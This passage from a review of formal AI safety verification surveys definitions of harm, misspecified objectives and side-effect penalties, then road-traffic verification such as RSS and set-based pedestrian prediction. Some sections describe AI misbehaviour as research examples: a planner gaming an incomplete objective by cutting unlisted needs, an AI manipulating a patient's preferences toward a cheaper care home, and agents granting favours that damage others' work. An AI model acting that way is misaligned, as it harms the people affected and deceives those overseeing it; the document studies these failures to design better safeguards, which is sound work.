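- **H2.** For some alternative action x′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome.

The action *strictly* harms the person if a further condition holds:

- **H3.** The alternative x′ would not in fact have led to anything worse than o.

H3 can fail while H2 holds because of how Beckers and colleagues define causation. When they ask what would have happened under x′, they can hold some other facts as they actually were. They need this for cases like that of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died without it. Holding fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him makes the heart attack count as the cause.

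Their main example is a self-driving car whose passenger, Bob, is not watching the road. A stationary car appears eight seconds ahead. The system's rules allow a driver ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, and he is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more. Bob's utility is 0 if he hits the car, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 1 if he escapes unhurt.

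Suppose the model gives the system two options, doing nothing or steering into the fence, and Bob's default is to be unhurt, so d = 1. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because, if we keep fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt had his car not steered into the fence. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him. But H3 fails, because if the system had really done nothing, Bob would have hit the stationary car. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Bob answers that if the system had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car. If he is right about his driving, the harm is strict once the model includes that option.

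| Options in the model | Bob's default | Harm? | Strict harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or hit the fence | No injury (1) | Yes | No |
| Do nothing, hit the fence, or alert Bob | No injury (1) | Yes | Yes, if he could have swerved in time |
| Either of these sets | Lesser injury (0.5) | No | No |

The last row applies the definition to someone who thinks a passenger eight seconds from a crash can't expect to escape unhurt. All the rows describe the same injury and differ only in the modeller's choices.

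Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows what people disagree about. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. They also describe a hospital whose AI reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The patient's family uses a doctor's diagnosis as the default, while the hospital uses the best available policy. A court can hear both sides, but a verifier needs a value for d before the plan runs. It could accept a plan only if the plan passes under both defaults, but it would then reject more plans.

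Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the causal test. Dalrymple and colleagues give a shortened version of this definition in an appendix. In their version, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Under that test, a system with only two options doesn't harm Bob, since doing nothing would have been worse. They call the definition a starting point and say that covering utilities and knock-on effects in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

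The rival definition in Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares an action with a default *action* instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines, the obvious default action, could then never harm anyone, even a patient who has a severe allergic reaction to the drug. Richens and his co-authors object in turn that an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful in any ordinary sense. For a verifier, the advantage of a default action is that engineers can simulate it, whereas they would have to negotiate a default utility.

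### Harm compared with doing nothing

The most obvious default action is to do nothing. In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann gives an example of such a specification, which limits how likely harm may be in comparison with what would happen if the AI did nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm under π, given h) − P(harm under no action, given h) ≤ δ for every h in H

where δ is the largest increase in risk that the specification allows. This solves a problem with absolute limits. Suppose that the patient with the tablets has a weekly risk of 13 percent without reminders, and that reminders halve her missed mornings, which brings the risk down to about 7 percent. An absolute limit of 5 percent rejects the reminder system and leaves her with the 13 percent. The relative limit accepts it, even with δ at zero.

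Designers still have to decide what "nothing" means. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes the usual options in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. If the world is compared with its starting state, the AI is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as a storm. Comparing it with a world in which the AI had never acted avoids this. A third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the AI is never penalized for doing nothing.

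On the electricity network, stepwise inaction can miss danger that the AI created earlier. Suppose the AI opens breaker 14 at 23:40, leaving the hospital with a single line, and that line begins to overheat at 02:00. Doing nothing at 02:00 counts as harmless, even though the AI created the danger. If designers instead compare the outcome with a world in which the AI had never acted, they count the outage against it. But this comparison becomes hard to calculate after the AI has run the network for a year. It also becomes too lenient once the control room has let its engineers go, because nobody would be switching anything without the AI, and almost any plan is better than that. Similarly, if a clinic stopped telephoning its patients when it bought a reminder system, comparing the system with "no reminders" overstates its benefit.

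### Boundaries around a person

Dalrymple has also proposed a definition that needs no utilities and no default. It uses the Markov blanket, a concept from probability theory. The Markov blanket of a group of variables is a set of surrounding variables that screens the group off from everything else:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

For a person, the inside might be her heart rate, her tissues and her thoughts. The blanket would then be everything that passes between her and the world: the air she breathes, the heat and pressure on her skin, what she eats, sees and hears, and what she says and does. The position of breaker 14 can affect her heart only through the blanket. If you already know the temperature of her bedroom and the air coming from her ventilator, you learn nothing more about her heart from the breaker's position.

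Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple wants to express most of what an AI must not do as violations of such blankets. Bullets, electric shocks and viruses all enter a person from outside, so a rule against crossing the boundary covers them without anyone having to decide how bad each one is.

In notes included in Kolly and Segerie's post, Dalrymple writes that this approach probably couldn't ensure that people don't die of cancer, because cancer arises inside the blanket. Preventing it would conflict with preserving the boundary, whereas preventing violence and pandemics would not. So the rule doesn't count a growing tumour as a harm, and it would also stop an AI from removing one. It would rule out much of medicine, since surgery and injections cross the boundary for the patient's good. The rule could allow crossings that the patient consents to, but the specification would then have to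 define valid consent, which is as hard to formalise as harm.

A person can also be harmed when something they need does not cross the boundary. In a power failure, for example, a patient on a ventilator may stop receiving air. Davidad's 2022 draft partly covers this case with a baseline minimum of good things, such as access to resources that support at least a person's previous standard of living.

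More fundamentally, the blanket shows how influence reaches a person but not which influences are bad. A lullaby and a sound loud enough to cause deafness both enter through the ear. Someone still has to add the 80-decibel limit, so boundaries organise a list of prohibitions more than they replace it. Davidad compares such lists to laws, which have made life much safer without capturing all of morality. That seems a fair defence, since he aimed to prevent catastrophe, not to protect each patient on a ward.

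### What happens to whatever the list leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves results about an AI whose objective omits some of what people care about. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility U increases with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent all of them from increasing indefinitely. The AI's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and increases with each of those.

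Their first theorem is that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose some unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum. The AI could take a little from it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards its score. The score would go up, so the AI hadn't yet reached its optimum.

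For example, suppose a ward has 12 nurse-hours to divide among monitoring, giving medication and talking with patients. Each activity is worth the square root of its hours, so the first hour of an activity adds more value than the sixth. The planner counts only monitoring and medication. At the start, the nurses spend a lot of their time talking with patients.

| Monitoring | Medication | Conversation | Planner's score | Real value to patients |
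|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The planner's score rises from row to row. The real value also rises at first, so an early evaluation would show success, but the ward ends up worse off than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simulated recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. People eventually end up worse off whichever two of these attributes the objective includes.

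A second theorem concerns how much they lose. Under two conditions, optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the AI uses. First, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the ward, tend to produce this. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

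The ward meets the second condition only if having no conversation at all is very bad. Someone recovering from a minor operation may only be bored without it, but if a confused patient who can't use the call button is in pain, a nurse may discover it only through conversation. The theorem also depends on competition for resources. If nurses can talk while they take a patient's blood pressure, conversation takes no extra time and the planner gains nothing by eliminating it.

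Adding items to the list can cause a different problem when an item is only a means to the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which the objective gives a small reward for an intermediate step. The best policy under that objective is to stay at that step forever, because reaching the goal would mean a long wait before the next reward. Monitoring a patient is also a means, so a planner that earns points for each monitored hour can score higher by keeping a healthy patient on the ward.

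### Limits that can be fully met

Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this theorem by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, in order to relieve optimisation pressure. The theorem assumes an objective that always rewards more. But a specification such as "at least four hours of monitoring and three of medication" gives the planner no reason to take further hours from conversation once it has met both minimums.

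On the ward this leaves five hours free. There are 21 ways to divide them in whole hours among the three activities, and six of those give conversation no time. All 21 pass, so the verifier does not favor the humane ones, and the choice depends on what else the planner is trying to do. If it has no preference among them, conversation will probably get some time. But people usually give an AI a task as well as limits, and if the task is to keep staff costs down, the planner will send a nurse home five hours early. The theorem's reasoning then applies again, because the planner gains from every hour it cuts from an activity that has no limit of its own.

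Stricter limits can make the omission worse. If a hospital responds to an accident by requiring seven hours of monitoring and five of medication, the limits use up all 12 hours, and no permitted plan includes time for conversation. Patients then have nobody to talk to, even though the proof of safety for the listed harms is stronger than before.

Once somebody notices the problem with conversation, the hospital could fix it by adding a limit of one hour, but that wouldn't protect privacy, sleep or anything else that nobody has listed.

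### Penalties for side effects on other people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the AI has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any improvement in its score is then a real improvement. On the ward, conversation would stay at its original eight hours, and the planner could only redivide the other four between monitoring and medication. The ward already splits those evenly, which is the best division, so the patients would neither lose nor gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect it to remain difficult for an AI to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Researchers have tried to approximate this requirement by penalising changes to the world in general.

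They also prove that regular human correction can work. At each interval, a person looks at the state of the world and gives the AI a new objective that includes whatever now matters most at the margin. After a day without conversation, the ward sister would put conversation at the top of the list. This guarantees improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. This approach suits verifying a plan in short stretches, but it relies on the sister noticing what is missing.

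A general penalty on change doesn't distinguish moving a chair from frightening a patient. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that the changes people want to avoid are those that harm others, and trains agents to consider the future welfare and continued agency of those around them. Designers must choose how much weight to give each individual or group, and how much the agent cares about others compared with itself. The agent also needs some estimate of what is good for others. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) gets this estimate by having the agent assume that others find the same kinds of things rewarding as it does. This helps only as far as others resemble the agent, so it helps little when a program that schedules tablets has to estimate what is good for a patient.

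In 2020 the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* noted that existing work had studied how a single agent affects its environment, and listed settings with several agents as an open problem. Later experiments suggest that this problem is serious. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an AI assistant, its user and a bystander in simple grid worlds. An assistant that worked only for the user's benefit reduced the bystander's ability to act in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending largely on the assistant's objective and capability. This happened because the objective left out the bystander's interests, not because anyone had told the assistant to obstruct the bystander. These are toy worlds, so the percentages are weak evidence about homes or hospitals, but the mechanism is the same as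 on the ward.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured the effect of a penalty on language-model agents working on shared code. The agents can do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. Penalising damaging favours cut their share of all favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. Part of this improvement came from helping less, since the rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. Automatic feedback about which changes had broken something instead helped agents to keep granting favours in safer ways. Both methods depend on a check that detects the damage, as tests do for software, but a patient's loneliness triggers no such check.

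Experts can also write penalties by hand. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes planning agents that weigh penalties set jointly by domain experts and ethics specialists, on a scale such as 1 to 3. This makes the trade-offs easy to audit, but an action that breaks no written rule gets no penalty, however much it hurts someone.

### Should the world model include the social world?

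A specification can forbid humiliation or loneliness only if the world model has variables for them. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that most people who discuss world models think of physics, while the unforeseen effects of AI fall just as much on social life. He concludes that a world model must also cover social life and people's mental states. He wants a safety case to cover harms including long-term damage to institutions such as the rule of law and a free press.

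Worden's proposed system places a new module between the user and a language model. The module keeps a record of the "common ground", a linguistics term for what both parties to a conversation take as shared, including what each of them knows and wants. It translates both sides' words into symbols and checks them against a world model with physical, social and mental parts. If the conversation goes beyond what the system is certified to handle, the module blocks the language model's output or tells the user that it can't continue. He wants engineers to write the module and the world model as conventional software so that they can prove general facts about how both behave.

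Little of this exists. Worden has a working computational model of how two speakers keep their common ground aligned, but it comes from his earlier research on language and is not a safety device. The only test in the 2026 paper is of a separate proposal for an AI that designs programs along with proofs that they work. Worden asked several online AI services to write a program that computes the area of a circle and to explain why it was correct. Most but not all of the answers were right. The test did not involve social harm, so the paper gives no evidence that a social world model could predict such harm.

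Worden writes that theories of social life have vague limits and predict poorly, and he calls building such a model a "daunting research challenge". He suggests using broad ranges of probability, which would make the system block more actions. Even with an accurate model of the user, the right response may be unclear. People tend to believe that a chatbot has feelings, for example, and Worden doesn't know how a safety module should respond, except in clear cases such as a user in a dangerous state of mind.

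His case against neural networks is weaker than his case for a wider scope. He says that nobody can prove general properties of a large network, but Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. His claim that a language model can't finish a legal game of chess is out of date. His case for a wider scope doesn't depend on either claim, but Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about manipulation would apply to a module that models what each user believes and feels.

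### Harms that don't show in what people do

A coarse model of people that records only their actions misses harms that leave those actions unchanged. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested how people in the United States and Britain react when a political campaign uses AI to contact them. Their stated willingness to take part did not change measurably in either country, so a world model that tracked only willingness would have shown no measurable effect. But people found the outreach less acceptable, felt a greater threat to their freedom and thought worse of the organisation behind it.

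People in both countries also said they were more likely to avoid the campaign in future, so a loss of trust may show up in behaviour later. For example, patients who resent their reminders might answer them for a month and then turn off the phone, which a model that covers a single week would miss. Harm to dignity is even harder to detect from behaviour, because a patient may keep taking her tablets indefinitely even if the system reminding her talks to her like a child.

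Totals and averages can hide other harms. If 20,000 households lose an average of two minutes of power a night, that could mean 83 households have no power for the whole eight hours and the rest have no interruption. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion to their causal definition, Beckers and colleagues discuss why adding up harms goes wrong. If a hospital took the organs of a healthy passer-by to save several patients, total harm might fall. And if a headache counts as any harm at all, enough headaches outweigh one early death. They sketch a way of calculating harm that also considers how it falls on different groups.

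The simplest remedy is for the specification to set a limit for each person instead of an average. The limit has to cover a long enough period, or the AI can choose the same 83 households every night. Somebody also has to decide how much risk each person should bear. Ammann treats this as an open research question and wants the people affected to deliberate about it. Kolly and Segerie ask who would count as a stakeholder in such negotiations, and how much weight each would have.

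Every definition so far has trouble with manipulation. A sound limit doesn't exclude persuasive words, because they are quiet, and a boundary doesn't either, because they enter through the ears and eyes like any other words. The causal definition depends on a utility function, which the AI may be able to change. Suppose a patient rates living at home at 1 and living in a care home at 0.4, with a default of 0.8. After weeks of messages from an AI that finds care homes cheaper to serve, she moves, and now rates the care home at 0.9. The AI harmed her according to her old preferences but not her new ones. Beckers and colleagues leave open whose utility function to use. Designers could use her preferences from before the AI arrived, but then an AI that changed her mind by telling her the truth about her health might also count as harmful. None of these definitions separates honest persuasion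 from manipulation, which is another reason to restrict what the AI may say.

Designers can at least search for omissions before they deploy a system. Davidad's 2022 draft includes AI services that look for courses of events that meet every current requirement but that people would strongly disapprove of. On the ward, such a search should soon turn up the plan with no conversation, and someone could then add a limit. This is probably the best use of AI in writing specifications, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. But the search can produce only events that the world model can describe. If the model records how nurses spend their time but has no variable for a patient's humiliation, the search can find the missing hours of conversation but not the humiliation.

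## Verification studies in road traffic

The main danger of bad driving is a collision, which a world model can express using only positions and speeds. Engineers can therefore verify a car's plans without first defining harm to someone's dignity or peace of mind. They can also use physical limits, because tyres, engines and legs restrict how quickly anyone can change speed. Road traffic is therefore a good place to look for a behaviour set that is correct and still leaves useful plans, if one exists.

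### How far behind to drive

The best-known model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which in its simplest form covers one car following another along a single lane. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to counting test miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing by statistics alone that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after every change to the planning software.

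RSS calculates the minimum gap the rear car needs so that it never hits the front car. In the worst case, the front car, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car, travelling at speed v, may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

The rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² while it reacts, and its speed is then v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed u stops after u²/2b, so the rear car needs a further (v + aρ)²/2b. The front car stops after w²/2B. The gap has to cover the difference:

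d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

If the result is negative, any gap is sufficient. The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, which is enough because the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. Once the rear car is faster, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so if a gap remains then, the cars never collided.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a minimum braking deceleration of 4 m/s². It needs 139.4 metres to stop.

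| Hardest braking by the front car | Front car stops after | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 83.2 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.0 m | 94.4 m |
| No limit | 0 m | 139.4 m |

The behaviour set for the driver in front consists of everything up to the limit B. In the last row, the rear car treats every car ahead as already stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow.

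The rear car's own brakes matter even more. If engineers could rely on it braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the 83-metre gap would shrink to 21 metres. As with the tablet dispenser, better equipment helps more than a better estimate of what people do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend their safety argument to a whole journey. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within the reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was safe just before this began, so no collision can happen during the braking, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. A car applies the rule to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit, so it doesn't have to check every combination of its neighbours' possible actions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the car-following rule with a machine-checked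 proof and extends the proof to program code.

All of this depends on B, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. Suppose the rear car stays 83 metres behind because its designers assumed 8 m/s², but the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car is 11 metres short and hits the front car at about 34 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as B.

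### Causing an accident and being in one

RSS guarantees that a car will never cause a collision, but not that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. Under RSS, a road user causes a collision by failing to respond as the rules require. If everyone obeyed the rules, there would be no collisions.

This specification is narrower than any of the definitions of harm discussed earlier, because it doesn't count a death against the car if another driver caused the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly make up for this by also requiring the car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. But the car plans its evasive manoeuvre assuming that the other driver will carry on as before, so the manoeuvre may not prevent the accident.

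The same approach covers pedestrians. Under RSS, a woman standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. If she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at the same rate, she travels 50 centimetres, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the same values produce only about 5 metres.

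If a pedestrian waits at a red light, the car has priority and can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS.

### IEEE 2846 and "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions. It requires designers to consider a minimum set of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviours of other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains the term as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

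Under the standard, engineers identify, for each scenario, the features of another road user's movement that could bring that person closer to the automated car, and set a limit on each. When the car follows another vehicle, the only relevant feature is how hard the vehicle in front can brake. For a pedestrian who crosses the road away from a crossing, Certad and colleagues list nine limits, including those on her speed, how sharply she can turn and how far she can waver sideways.

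The standard doesn't set values for these limits, and *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that it leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. A companion recommended practice (IEEE, 2024) describes ways to find and validate values. Certad and colleagues took their values from recorded traffic. According to IEEE's *WG* page, the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

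Leaving the values open can make automated cars unsafe with each other. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard includes no conformity test, doesn't say how the automated car itself should behave, and gives no assurance that two conforming cars are safe with each other. For example, one manufacturer might assume that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² while another sells a car that brakes at 10 m/s². The first car could then run into the second even if both satisfy the standard.

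Even so, many AI systems have no written list of limits. Jie Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, where ARIA's SAFER-ADS project is based, discusses this gap in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. Zou (2026) observes that learned world models predict well but often leave operating assumptions and admissible behaviour outside the model. Her example is a car that engineers have validated for certain conditions. When visibility deteriorates, the car has to detect that an assumption has failed and work out what this means for its safety. In the terms used here, Zou wants the behaviour set to be an explicit part of the world model. Her post doesn't cover how a driver or a pedestrian would appear in it, so York's approach to modelling people remains open.

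### Every place a road user could reach

RSS has separate definitions for lanes, junctions and car parks. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed a more uniform method, set-based prediction. *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, by Althoff and Magdici, describes a program that computes every place each road user could occupy, and the car stays out of all of them. Althoff and Magdici object to using a probability distribution over other people's movements instead, because it can't be used to prove that a manoeuvre is free of collisions.

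Koschi, Pek and colleagues apply the method to pedestrians in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*. They start by limiting a pedestrian's speed to 2 m/s, roughly the speed at which walking turns into running, and acceleration to 0.6 m/s².

The program then computes where she could be at each later moment. By speeding up, slowing down or turning, she can end up at most ½ × 0.6 × t² metres from the point she would reach after t seconds at her present velocity. If she is standing still, this distance is 0.3 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after two. After five seconds it would be 7.5 metres, but the limit on her speed reduces it to 6.7. The program computes one area from the acceleration limit and another from the speed limit and keeps only their overlap, which still contains every movement that respects both. It then adds 35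 centimetres for the width of her body and covers whole intervals of time, so that it includes her positions between checks.

Next, the program removes places that traffic law forbids her to enter, such as most of the roadway. The car's planner looks for a route that never touches the area that remains.

Finally, each plan needs a fallback, such as braking to a halt in a place where the car can safely stay. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a car that drives the first short part of a plan only if the program has verified that part together with the fallback that follows it. If the next round of planning produces nothing the program can verify, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round, so it always has a verified plan to follow. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning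 of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff check plans during the drive because no two traffic situations are alike and there are too many to verify in advance. Koschi and Althoff (2020) tried a version on the road in a BMW, described in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, and it can update its predictions 50 times a second.

The geometry is exact, but the limits on pedestrian acceleration are a matter of judgement. Koschi, Pek and colleagues took 0.6 m/s² from labelled video. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose 2 m/s², and mention an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt. In the first second, a standing pedestrian can move up to 30 centimetres under the first limit and a metre under the second. If the sensors measure a pedestrian moving faster than the assumed maximum speed, the Munich program raises that maximum to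 slightly more than the measured speed. Measurements are needed to determine whether real pedestrians stay within such limits.

### When people break the rules

Removing illegal behaviour makes the behaviour set much smaller. Without this step, a car could hardly drive past people on the pavement, because any of them might step into the road. Whether the step is sound depends on what the guarantee is meant to cover.

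The Munich group aims for what it calls legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines this as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Removing behaviour from the predicted set is sound for that purpose if the program removes only illegal behaviour. If engineers omit a rule, the set is only larger than necessary, but if their map omits a pedestrian crossing, the program removes legal behaviour and the guarantee no longer holds.

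Cutting forbidden places out of the area a driver could reach is easy, but it leaves in places the driver could reach only by breaking a rule on the way. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) removes those places too, for a road with a no-passing sign, by computing the set of all legal behaviours. The simple method is cautious because it overestimates where the driver could go, so the refinement gives the car more room without affecting safety.

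The removal is unsound for a guarantee that nobody gets hurt, because people cross on red. The Munich researchers know this, and their prediction tool, *SPOT*, drops an assumption about a road user as soon as it detects a violation, according to its CommonRoad page. The area that person is predicted to occupy then grows, so the car has to keep further away.

The program also predicts pedestrians' movements a short way ahead. A woman walking at 1.4 metres per second needs about 1.6 metres to stop if she slows down at 0.6 m/s². If she is heading straight for the road and is less than 1.6 metres from it, the program assumes that she will step into it, even though she hasn't yet broken any rule.

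Dropping the assumption helps only if the car still has time to respond. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², a car needs about 19 metres to stop. If someone who was standing still at the kerb steps out 15 metres ahead, the program drops its assumption at once, but the car cannot stop in time.

Children are the hardest case. Koschi and colleagues suggest that a separate intention-recognition system could switch the rules off in advance for a child playing beside the road. This precaution is sensible, but the child's safety would then depend on a system that the proof doesn't cover.

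*Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls failing to compensate for other people's mistakes a major flaw, and adds that physical limits on road users may be too conservative or unrepresentative. Koschi and Althoff reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than no guarantee, and that most probabilistic methods offer none.

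The reply is convincing for motorways, where everyone involved has a licence and the rules are simple, but weaker for pedestrians. Koschi, Pek and colleagues base their rules on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which they read as requiring drivers to take precautions even for pedestrians who break those rules. A car that does not allow for the chance that a child will run out may therefore be driving illegally.

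### People hidden from view

A pedestrian behind a parked van has no measured position or speed, so the program has no starting point for its prediction. The cautious solution is to assume that someone is behind any such van.

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer place one virtual vehicle at each edge of the car's field of view where traffic with right of way could emerge. It represents a set of possible vehicles, at any position along the edge and at any speed up to, for example, 110 percent of the speed limit. The program predicts where all of them could go, as it does for vehicles it can see. Orzechowski and colleagues exclude drivers who speed so badly that an accident would be their own fault.

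Koschi and Althoff extend the idea to hidden pedestrians, for whom the choice of limits matters a great deal. Suppose a woman stands behind a van, one metre from the path of an approaching car, and the car detects her as soon as she starts to move. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows the highest speed from which the car can always stop by the time she reaches its path.

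| The hidden pedestrian | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from rest at 0.6 m/s² | 1.8 s | 38 km/h |
| Starts from rest at 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 14 km/h |
| Is already running at 10 km/h | 0.4 s | None |

A car that allowed for a pedestrian running out from behind a van couldn't pass the van at all. RSS avoids this by assuming that a hidden pedestrian won't run into the road. This keeps traffic moving, but the proof doesn't cover a child who chases a ball from behind a van, which is one of the most familiar dangers of driving in a town. A town could instead set a low speed limit or ban parking near a school, and either would make the car safer without any assumption about the child.

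Some of the caution about hidden vehicles is unnecessary, because a vehicle can't be behind the van now if the car would have seen it get there. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses successive observations to narrow down what a hidden area could contain, so that the car can drive more efficiently and keep its guarantee. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) considers a hidden vehicle possible only if it could have reached its position in a way consistent with several earlier views, the map and the limits on its movement. This is the best way to narrow a behaviour set, because it removes only what the evidence rules out, but it depends on the sensors having detected everything in view.

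### The freezing robot

In robotics, over-caution in crowds is called the "freezing robot" problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). When a robot has to cross a busy space, its planner may classify every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, while people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

In the Munich method, the predicted area around a standing pedestrian, including her body, has a radius of about 1.55 metres after two seconds. If two people stand three metres apart, their areas overlap and block the way between them. After three seconds the radius is about three metres, so people six metres apart block the way.

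Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person more accurately doesn't address why a robot gets stuck in a dense crowd. There may be no gap wide enough even if the robot knows exactly where everyone would go without it. People get through because they make room for one another, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles can't use this. Trautman and Krause therefore built a statistical model of how pedestrians and a robot adjust to each other, and tested it on recordings of people entering and leaving a building.

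Their model helps a robot choose a good path, but a verifier can't use it without changes. It can predict that a pedestrian will probably step aside, whereas a worst-case guarantee also has to cover a pedestrian who doesn't step aside because she is looking at her phone.

RSS deals with the same problem by including cooperation in the behaviour set. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to slow down. They reject it as over-cautious, since the car would block traffic while it waited for a large enough gap. RSS instead assumes that the driver behind will react within a certain time and then brake at a certain minimum rate. The proof can use this limit on how people respond like any other limit, but it then depends on the other driver paying attention. Koschi and Althoff's *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* similarly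 adds the influence of vehicles on one another to set-based prediction.

Another reply is to require only what Koschi and Althoff call passive safety, which means that a vehicle must be at rest when a collision occurs. A slow delivery robot that can stop in half a second then needs to predict people only half a second ahead. In that time, the area a standing pedestrian could occupy is still barely wider than her body, so the robot would rarely freeze. Passive safety doesn't help a car on a motorway, which needs several seconds to stop and can't safely stand still in a traffic lane.

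RSS is still somewhat over-cautious, even on a motorway. The 83-metre gap in the example takes nearly three seconds to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves note that drivers at that speed commonly keep much less than 45 metres.

### SanDRA: checking a language model's manoeuvres

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares formal methods with simulation and road tests. It finds that formal methods can cover a whole range of situations but use the least realistic models. Researchers can measure whether these models make a car too cautious, at least in simulation.

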